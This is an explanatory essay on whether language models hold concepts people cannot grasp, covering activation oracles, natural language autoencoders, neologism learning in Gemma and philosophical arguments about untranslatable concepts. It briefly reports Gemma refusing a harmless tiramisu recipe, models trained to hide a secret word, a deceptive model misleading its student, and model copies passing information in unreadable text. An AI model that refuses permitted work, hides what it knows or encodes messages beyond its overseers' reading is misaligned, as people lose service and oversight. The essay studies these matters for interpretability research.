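A player who has just studied a dozen surprising solutions may start looking for surprising moves everywhere, which could raise the scores even if the player had learned none of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Their reply is reasonable, but the study had no control group to test it. The AI students did have a control, the copy trained on random positions. A similar control for people would be a group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts in the final test.

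The players may also have learned something about AlphaZero that was broader than any one concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the number of pieces it has, and that it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A grandmaster who picked up these habits would solve more puzzles of many kinds. The habits would be useful to learn, but they would not be the category that any one vector represents.

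If someone matched AlphaZero's moves in every new position where a concept mattered, it would be hard to deny that they had grasped the concept. But the players matched its moves less than half the time, and a player can choose the same move for a different reason. Nobody asked them to sort new positions by concept, which would have been a more direct test.

The experts' comments show that they could understand individual plans. One gave ordinary chess reasons for the quiet queen move, explaining that it stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for the later pawn sacrifice. It is harder to see what several plans have in common, which the researchers couldn't fully state either. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can learn from a machine that plays better than they do, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts in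 its activations.

### Adding a word to a model's vocabulary

Chess players can learn from positions alone, but most people would like an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining a new word and teaching it to the model first.

A language model converts each word or word fragment in its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word w with its own embedding, E_w, and put the word into ordinary requests. For each request x, they supply a preferred answer y_c and a rejected one y_r, and then solve:

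minimise the average of L(x, y_c, y_r) by changing only E_w

The loss L is small when the model is much more likely to give the preferred answer than the rejected one. The model's other weights stay frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a request doesn't contain the new word.

Two of their three examples teach a human concept to Google's language model Gemma. The first replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma never met the length requirements in their test when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often when it used the new word.

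The second example concerned variety. When Gemma has to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always says 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it has only about a 20 per cent chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would give a 69 per cent chance after ten guesses. A new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied. The word was trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer differed from earlier ones.

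The third example goes in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them itself. The researchers then trained a word, "good" marked as Gemma's version, using the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive text that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Although the training had never used the word with "not", Gemma's answers averaged 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not good" ones, and it sometimes refused to answer, even when the request was for a tiramisu recipe.

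Gemma gives most answers a 4, so this difference is noticeable but small. The word lets people request more of whatever Gemma scores highly, but they still have to read the results and work out what that is. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether readers could then predict Gemma's scores for new answers.

### Asking the model what its word means

A model might be able to describe its new word directly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple behaviours in a small version of Gemma 3 and asked the model what they meant. The training examples contained no descriptions of the words, yet for a word that produced wrong answers, the model wrote that such answers show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

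A model's fluent description of a new word may be made up, so the researchers tested each description by putting it in place of the word in a request and measuring whether the model's behaviour stayed the same. On their scale, 0 is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100 is the behaviour in the training examples. To get the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarise the answers.

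| Behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The longer descriptions usually worked almost as well as the words themselves. This may be partly because Gemini could detect that the answers were short or rude even if Gemma hadn't described them that way. The researchers suspect that something similar happened with "like".

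The single-word synonyms were stranger. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma's suggestions included "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never seen the new word, but its median length also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect.

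The concept behind "lack" is brevity, which people already understand, so only the name is alien. Some other odd synonyms may be left over from the start of training. For example, the embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the embedding for "single", and its suggested synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect on behaviour.

People had chosen all seven behaviours, so the descriptions were of concepts that people already had. In another experiment, which came closer to a machine-only concept, the researchers trained a word for answers that a Gemini model gave a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent with five examples instead. But the substitution results cover only the seven simple behaviours, so they don't show whether Gemma could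 have explained this new word.

The substitution test also measures whether a description works on a model, which can differ from whether it informs a person. "Lack" worked on the model, but someone told that the new word meant "lack" would probably not guess that the answers would be one sentence long.

### Translating activations into text

Other researchers train one model to describe another's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about activations. They put a placeholder, such as a question mark, in the question and add an activation vector from the model under study to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder's position. The oracle then answers in ordinary English.

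The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it had to answer questions about instructions the model had received. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about things like sentiment, and in the rest it had to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

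An oracle could recover the original text from the activations and answer from that. The secret-word test guards against this because the word never appears in the text. Another test used models trained on invented facts about fictional people. Oracles were given only the activations from a sentence containing a person's name, then asked about details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for the openly available models answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they can recover the text, and proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once.

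Oracles have another limitation for studying machine-only concepts. The researchers need to know the right answer to each training question, except in the task of predicting nearby words, so they ask about things that people can already label. In this respect, an oracle resembles a large collection of probes that people can question in English.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of this dependence on labels. Their system resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a passage of English in place of the list of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation vector h into text, and a second copy, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

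‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers. The share is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

Some of the resulting descriptions were useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to English requests. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the request into English but left the reply in another language.

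The researchers also edited a description to see how Claude's output would change. Claude was writing a couplet whose second line would end in "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. At a suitable strength, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

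### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Their example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second part could be false or missing without lowering the reconstruction score. Similarly, "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas without explaining why Texas matters to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

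Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence on this when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the topic also helped. All these claims were about the text Claude was reading, which anyone can check, and Šekrst and Geld point out that none were about what Claude was doing with it. The edited couplet is stronger evidence because it tests the description by its effect on Claude's output. It shows that the activation influences the rhyme, but not whether "plan" is the right word for that activation.

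A description can also score well by copying. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive words or word fragments from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 words or fragments of the text, and no description, recovered 0.64 of the variation, while the full system recovered about 0.8. Copying can therefore earn much of the score without any interpretation, though it may do little harm at present, since the system did well on the study's other evaluations.

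### Can ordinary English convey a machine-only concept?

People can clearly describe some of a model's concepts in language they already have. "Contains the letters 'coff'" is ordinary English, and so is a description of the wave that groups 0, 8 and 105 in modular addition, with a little mathematics added. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but object that it could be long and awkward, like having to define a house every time one mentioned it. A new word would be a convenient abbreviation, but people would still need the definition or good examples to learn it.

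It is less certain whether current systems would produce such a definition. The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text. The natural language autoencoders write English because they begin by imitating summaries written by Claude, and because training penalizes large departures from that style. In early experiments without the imitation stage, some systems produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved, so two copies of a model can evidently pass information in text that people can't read.

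With the imitation stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the description's meaning. But a verbaliser that has to write like Claude summarising a text will tend to use familiar themes. If an activation represents an unfamiliar category, using the nearest familiar phrase may be enough to get much of the available score.

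These descriptions are also most often right about familiar themes. In the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, general claims about the topic were more accurate than specific ones. A description might correctly identify a text's topic as Korean historical records but name a source the text never mentioned. The researchers advise reading for recurring themes and checking anything important by other means. That is sensible for investigating a model's behaviour, but themes are too coarse to distinguish "refers to coffee" from "contains 'coff'", or "sentiment" from Gemma's version of "good".

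The descriptions miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variation. The missing part could include concepts that only machines have, but it could equally consist of details that would take too many words, since each description has fewer than 500 words and word fragments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that some information is "unverbalizable", such as a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't report.

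Descriptions might be able to combine familiar parts into something new. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used word analogies to show that the translation from activations to text is compositional, meaning that parts of an activation correspond to parts of the description. Researchers could test whether descriptions can convey a new concept by training a model to use an invented category that nobody has a word for, then checking whether people who read the descriptions can sort new cases correctly.

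### Learning through conversation

The grandmasters studied fixed examples and couldn't query AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would help them find out why it hadn't chosen those moves.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models act as teachers that keep track of what a student knows and choose explanations to suit. They imagine a chess tutor that notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term planning. The tutor introduces a concept under a new name, "super_chess_37", sets puzzles that are slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answers questions. This approach comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn best from tasks they can manage only with help.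 The paper contains no experiments.

Kim and colleagues propose a clearer test of learning than the one in the chess study. After the lessons, the student predicts what the model would do in new cases, such as whether Gemma would score an answer highly or whether a certain neuron would be active. When nobody can check the prediction directly, they would use practical results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

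The main difficulty is that a model may describe its own concepts inaccurately. Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers by another method, and a model acting as a tutor could similarly teach a clear, memorable and false account. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do and that a deceptive model could mislead its student, and they recommend other methods when safety is at stake. Conversations also vary with the student, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students during development, but a concept that a language model learns easily might still be hard for a person.

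A student can also test their understanding without relying on the tutor's explanations, by inventing a borderline case, predicting the verdict and checking what the model does. Someone learning Gemma's version of "good" could submit a plain but correct answer alongside a flowery but wrong one. A visitor to Wittgenstein's wood-sellers could learn their rule the same way, by rearranging the logs and asking the price each time.

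## Could some of a model's concepts be beyond human understanding?

If people fail to learn a model's concept, that doesn't prove it is alien, meaning beyond human understanding even with help. Long before language models existed, philosophers were arguing about whether anything could prove a concept alien, usually by imagining languages that nobody can translate.

### Languages nobody could translate

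Some linguists and historians of science have held that different peoples or periods have conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, so unlike one another that thoughts in one have no counterparts in another. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Davidson (1974) argued that we can't make sense of this idea. He pointed out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought the Hopi language too alien to match up with English, used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

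Davidson counts two conceptual schemes as different only if we can't translate between the languages that express them. He considers a very short argument against such schemes: any evidence that we could not interpret an activity in our language would also be evidence that it was not speech. If visitors from another planet made noises that resisted every attempt at translation, we would have no reason to think they were talking rather than humming. Davidson accepts the conclusion but finds the argument unsatisfactory as it stands, because it does little more than define a language as something we can translate.

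Davidson's longer argument starts from the idea that a conceptual scheme is a set of sentences that fits reality, or all possible experience of it. He replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be a set of mostly true sentences that we can't translate. But to apply the word "true" to a foreign language, we rely on statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the first. Davidson thought we don't understand truth in a language apart from translation, so we don't understand what an alien scheme would be either. Wang, in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects that this refutes only Quine's notion of a conceptual scheme, which relativists don't need.

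Davidson accepted that translation can fail on a smaller scale, since a language may contain a predicate that matches nothing in ours. We can recognise the gap because speakers of both languages talk about the same objects and most of what they say does translate. An unfamiliar category in a language model would usually be a case like this, since the model processes text that people wrote and many of its other categories resemble ours. So even if Davidson's argument against wholly alien schemes succeeds, it doesn't rule out individual concepts that we have no words for.

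### Seeing a category without translating it

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker accepts as true. Researchers who study a network can also measure a direction in its activations on any input, and change it. If a direction had high values on an odd assortment of inputs that nobody could describe, but changing it altered the model's output in a regular way, we would have evidence that the model uses a category before anyone had translated it. The protein features that Adams and colleagues found come close to this, because they help to predict a protein's properties but match no known function.

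Davidson's short argument is weaker when applied to networks, because we can tell that a network uses a direction without interpreting it. A follower of Davidson could answer that we have found a mechanism and not yet a concept. Kidneys also sort molecules in a regular way, and we don't credit them with thoughts. To claim that a direction represents something, and sometimes misrepresents it, we would have to say what it represents. This answer seems right about content, but a way of sorting inputs can affect a model's output whether or not it amounts to a thought.

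Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, make a similar reply to Davidson. They imagine that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. We would know that the system was classifying things, but our language might have no word or combination of words that matched its category. Davidson's method might not apply at all, because it works by attributing beliefs and desires to a speaker, and an AI system may have neither.

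Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with an AI concept we don't share. We could look for a concept of our own that is similar to it or covers part of it, which they call bridging. We could also adopt the system's concept by introducing a word for whatever it picks out, which they call integration. They also describe a case where this would be much harder, in which a map-making system keeps redesigning its maps until they mix spatial, temporal and political relations and no longer use separate symbols for separate things. We could not simply coin a word for what such a map shows, because we wouldn't know whether any part of it named a thing, described one or did something else.

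Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that human languages can represent anything that any language can, if we introduce new words in the right way. For example, if we overheard angels using the term "flurg", we could decide that our word F refers to whatever they refer to by it. He thinks more elaborate versions of this trick can cover everything else. He is responding to Matti Eklund, who thinks it would be a miracle if every possible language resembled the ones we know, according to *Alien Structure* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

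Richardson accepts that a person can know that F means the same as "flurg" and still be unable to think what an angel thinks on hearing it. Thinking that thought may take mental abilities people don't have. People who use the word that Hewitt and colleagues trained for Gemma's version of "good" are in a similar but milder position.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The best-known reply to Davidson comes from Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which Edward (2009) quotes and criticises in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel took Davidson to hold that anything that exists must be conceivable to us. He asked readers to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand some truths that we do. Beings as far above us as we are above them might understand things that we never could.

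Edward thinks this shows only why Nagel's view is intuitive. Davidson departed from intuition because of his argument about truth and translation, and Nagel doesn't discuss the part of that argument that Davidson took from the logician Alfred Tarski.

Edward gives the example of a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow. Further tests show that the child will never follow any but the simplest cases. The child isn't missing a concept, since the explanation uses only ideas the child already has, such as "king" and "move". A truth can therefore be expressible in a person's own language and still be beyond them. If so, Davidson and Nagel could both be right, because we might be able to translate everything superior beings said without understanding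 the translation.

This describes our position with a neural network well. We have a complete account of the network in mathematics that we understand, consisting of its weights and the instructions for multiplying and adding them. In that sense, nothing in it is untranslatable. If we can't understand one of its categories, that is probably because every accurate description of the category is too long or intricate for a person to follow.

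A description can also be long because the person writing it lacks a concept. Someone without the idea of waves would have to describe the unit that favours 0, 8 and 105 in modular addition with a list of 113 values. When researchers can't find a short description of a category, there may be none, or they may lack the concept they need to write one, and they have no general way to tell which.

### Explanatory Optimism

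Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hope that alien concepts are rare as an explicit conjecture. Under their strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as its implicit knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak principle replaces "everything" with "most". They regard the weak version as a precondition for reverse-engineering neural networks, since researchers could hardly explain a model if most of its important concepts were beyond human understanding.

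A universal computer can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. Minds above a certain threshold may be universal in a similar way, so that each can understand any explanation that another can. If people are above this threshold, a more capable machine might think faster and remember more, but we could in principle understand all of its ideas. This idea resembles one in the physicist David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

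The comparison with computers supports a weaker claim than this. The chess-playing transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied has 270 million weights. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, day and night, would take about 86 years to use each weight once. They could eventually work out the network's move this way and still have no idea why it was a good one. Universal computation guarantees only that a person can carry out the simulation, which Edward's child could in principle do too.

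Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a more demanding idea of understanding, in which an explanation must, roughly, be shorter than the observations it explains and let us predict new ones. They argue that a network can succeed on new inputs only because it has captured some regularity in its training data, so a short description should exist. But short descriptions aren't always readable. As they point out, compressing a computer file doesn't usually make it easier to understand.

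They acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the principle, and they leave it to others to define the complexity classes and look for a proof or a refutation. Interpretability research depends on the weak version, which makes it worth investigating but isn't evidence that it is true. The strong version would also be hard to refute in its present form. Whenever people failed to understand a system, a defender could ask for more time and better explanations, or say the system falls outside the undefined class.

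### Enough time for whom?

The strong principle assumes "sufficient time", along with memory devices, cognitive tools and concise explanations. A concept might be understandable under these generous conditions and still be out of reach for a safety team that has a month to decide whether to release a model. Understanding it might also take a group of specialists, none of whom understands the whole. For many practical purposes, such a concept would be no more useful than an alien one, although a better method or more time could change that.

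What counts as success also depends on how much precision people need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. A rough account of a category may be enough to steer a model's output but not to guarantee what the model will do.

Whether the weak principle holds in a given case depends on the measure used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced English descriptions that captured most of the variation in a model's activations, so the descriptions pass by that standard. But Bushnaq found with sparse autoencoders that reconstructed activations can look nearly right and still leave out things a model needs. The small share of variation that the descriptions miss could contain the one category that matters for safety.

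### Do models converge on the same categories?

A more concrete approach is to check whether different networks form similar categories. If nearly all capable learners arrive at the same categories because of how the world is, we should expect humans to share many of them with AI models.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even though one kind processes pictures and the other text. The paper suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after Plato, who believed in an ideal reality behind appearances.

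One of their measures uses pairs of inputs, such as photographs and captions. Suppose we have 1,001 pairs, one of which shows a harbour. We find the ten photographs closest to the harbour photograph in the vision model's activations and the ten captions closest to the harbour caption in the language model's. If three pairs appear on both lists, the harbour scores 0.3. The similarity of the two models is the average score over all the pairs. With k neighbours and n pairs, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.01 here.

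Other measures compare all the distances or correlations at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these measures give large models inflated similarity scores. For instance, suppose we fill two layers of 100 neurons each with independent random numbers for 1,000 inputs, so that the layers have nothing in common. A popular measure called CKA gives them a similarity of about 0.09, on a scale where identical layers score 1. If each layer has 1,000 neurons instead, CKA gives about 0.5.

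Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions, so that each photograph went with a random one, and recalculated the similarity each time. They counted only the similarity between two models that exceeded what shuffled data would normally produce. If a study had reported the best match across layers, they also took the best match across layers in the shuffled data.

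After this correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The same inputs were still neighbours across models, but the distances between them differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs across models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that larger models agree more about which links belong to this set, but the trend is weaker when the links must also closely match in length. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that predict how a scene will change, within limits that depend on their design.

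*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar activations don't establish what the activations represent. Two networks that price wood, one by area and the other by volume, can agree perfectly about which piles are alike if all the piles have the same height. The paper also suggests that some of the reported convergence reflects chance correlations. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction deals with much of that problem, but it can't distinguish two rules that agree on every test input.

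Models can converge with each other without converging with people. Separately trained image classifiers, for example, rely on some of the same fragile patterns, which human vision barely responds to. A vision model and a language model may agree about photographs and captions partly because people chose what to photograph and how to describe it. The evidence of convergence makes it less likely that each large model has its own private system of categories, but it doesn't show how much of the models' common system people share.

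### Everyday and specialised concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a more general reason to expect convergence, the natural abstractions hypothesis. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo describes it as the idea that basic features of the world lead almost all cognitive systems to the same categories. A standard example is a gas in a room. Nobody could track every molecule, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of how the gas will affect its surroundings. Any learner that has to make such predictions would benefit from finding those quantities.

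People may still lack some natural abstractions, just as they lacked a precise concept of temperature for most of history. If a model discovered a new one, people could in principle find it too by studying the same part of the world.

People and models may share broad categories but differ in the details. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological experiments on how people sort everyday things. The models' groupings largely matched the human ones, putting birds with other birds, for example. But people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and the models' representations captured such differences in typicality only weakly.

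Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in compression. Any category gains simplicity by discarding some detail about its members. By their measures, language models make this trade more efficiently, while people keep distinctions that take more information to store but may be useful in varied situations. Their main comparison used representations of single words, so it is weaker evidence about categories that models form later, when they process whole passages. A category that keeps less detail than ours would also be unlikely to be an alien concept. Cappelen and Dever mention coarser contents as one of the easier cases for bridging, since we already have the richer version.

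Del Rivo expects the answer to depend on the kind of concept. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs or tables, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, so greater ability need not make these concepts stranger. But people keep replacing their theoretical concepts. We have much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks had, while our fundamental physics is new. Del Rivo thinks a system more capable than humans would probably invent new mathematics and physics, because better abstractions make hard problems easier, and perhaps because fundamental reality is very different from our picture of it.

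A third group consists of concepts that are useful only for a particular activity. Nobody would have invented the concept of a pawn without a game to use it in. AI systems will work in fields that people haven't divided into categories, and Del Rivo expects these systems to create many such concepts.

Some of these changes could require too much computation to be worthwhile. Quantum mechanics is more fundamental than classical mechanics, but it would be a wasteful way to calculate the path of a cannonball. Del Rivo expects this limit to matter less as systems become more advanced.

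The distinction is plausible, though the evidence for everyday concepts is mixed. Image classifiers can recognise cats partly by patterns that people can't see, which suggests that several sets of features may work equally well on ordinary photographs. These classifiers show that a model can be accurate about an everyday category without using the features people use. They don't refute Del Rivo's claim, which concerns what happens as ability approaches its limit.

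It also doesn't follow that people could never learn the theoretical concepts. Del Rivo compares the situation to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and tries to explain how they work. The physicist would have great difficulty, but the listeners' descendants learned the same physics with much the same brains, helped by centuries of mathematics and years of schooling. The example therefore shows only that the physics was far from what the listeners already knew. Del Rivo's argument doesn't show that we are like Nagel's nine-year-olds, who would be unable to follow after any amount of schooling.

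### Does greater ability widen the gap?

Hewitt and colleagues consider the view that models will become easier to understand simply by getting better. In a few years, language models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and computer code. The concepts they share with us may seem to have grown at the same rate, which would suggest that the remaining differences will disappear.

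Hewitt and colleagues disagree. They expect models to keep having peculiarities that people can't reason about, such as drastically changing an answer because of one meaningless word in a request. They also argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since people don't yet know how to do what only a machine can do.

This last step is too quick, because superior ability doesn't require different concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone without any concept that we lack, and Edward's chess players are better than the child at applying concepts they all share. A machine might surpass us by searching further or remembering more. It might also have new concepts, as AlphaZero seems to, but four grandmasters apparently learned something from studying AlphaZero's moves. Superhuman ability makes unfamiliar concepts more likely, but we need separate evidence to call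 any of them unintelligible.

Mathematical proofs could provide some of that evidence. If an AI system proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, and they could then follow the proof and even simplify it, that would count against the idea that any discovery beyond our current ability must rest on concepts beyond our understanding. But a written proof has to use definitions that readers or a proof-checking program can process, and language models learn their mathematics largely from human texts. The model's internal categories that led it to try one approach and not another might be quite different from the concepts in the proof, just as Claude's explanation of its addition did not match its method.

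Mathematicians might also fail to follow the proof. A computer can check every step of a suitably written proof even if nobody understands it, so mathematicians could have a correct proof and understand it no better than the child understood the forced checkmate. If experts worked on such a proof for years, with good tools and the model's help, and still couldn't explain why it worked, that would be better evidence of a limit on human understanding than any surprising move or unlabelled feature so far. Even then, the obstacle might be the proof's length rather than a concept people can't form.

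## Which tests show that a model's category is meaningful?

Researchers have proposed several tests because no single test covers both real categories that lack a good label and well-labeled categories that the model never uses.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns three widely accepted philosophical conditions for representation into experiments on language models. Activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

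The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property, in bits, before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the nouns are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit. Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) exactly for a large layer, but it can't be larger than a probe's expected loss (a measure of the probe's error). If that loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a noun is singular.

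To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher removes that information and checks whether the model's output gets worse. The intervention must make every successful probe for the property less certain, while barely changing the predictions of probes for other properties. The output must also get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it should give each about 50 per cent. If it switches to "was", the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

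Harding illustrates misrepresentation with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which BERT wrongly classifies as ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb changes the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the reverse test, in which a researcher copies information about a property into the activations for an input that lacks that property and checks whether the model makes the predicted mistake.

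*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like information and use but rejects misrepresentation as a condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain a model's successes and failures, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error.

The misrepresentation test can make a different rule look like a mistake. Suppose the network that prices wood by area learned from piles 2 feet high, at one coin per cubic foot. It charges 2 coins for a pile that covers 1 square foot and is 6 feet high, when the right price is 6. A researcher who thinks the network represents volume has a probe that reads this pile as 2 cubic feet. They change the activations until the probe reads 6, and the price rises to 6. The network seems to have misrepresented the volume, but a probe for area would have gone from 1 to 3 square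 feet, so the intervention changed another property and doesn't count. The test gives the right answer only if someone thinks to check area. Harding accepts that nobody can check every property, and expects that some of the ones worth checking will be "quite 'alien'".

### Predicting when a feature is active

If a label describes a feature correctly, someone who reads it should be able to predict when the feature will be active on new text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had one language model write a label from 40 short extracts that activated a feature. A second model, the scorer, then applied the label to other text. There are several ways to score its predictions:

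- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature will be at each word or word fragment, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- In detection, it judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether someone has marked the right words in a passage.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well labels fitted the text. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

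The choice of passages matters as much as the scoring method. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and its label fits 480 of the 10,000, including 80 of the 100 active ones.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Label doesn't fit | 20 | 9,500 | 9,520 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The label fits 80 per cent of the passages on which the feature is active, which is its recall. The feature is active on 80 of the 480 passages that the label fits, so the label's precision is 17 per cent. Anyone who used the label to predict that the feature was active would be wrong about five times out of six.

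A researcher who reads only the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly may find that the label fits them all. The 20 passages that activate the feature but don't fit the label may activate it more weakly and so come further down the list. The 400 passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature won't be on the list at all.

Adding random inactive passages hardly helps, because the label fits only about 4 per cent of them. In a test with all 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, the label would fit 80 active passages and about 4 inactive ones, so its precision would appear to be 95 per cent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports that its own evaluation has this weakness, because random samples rarely include near misses. A better check is to collect passages that fit the label and count how many activate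 the feature.

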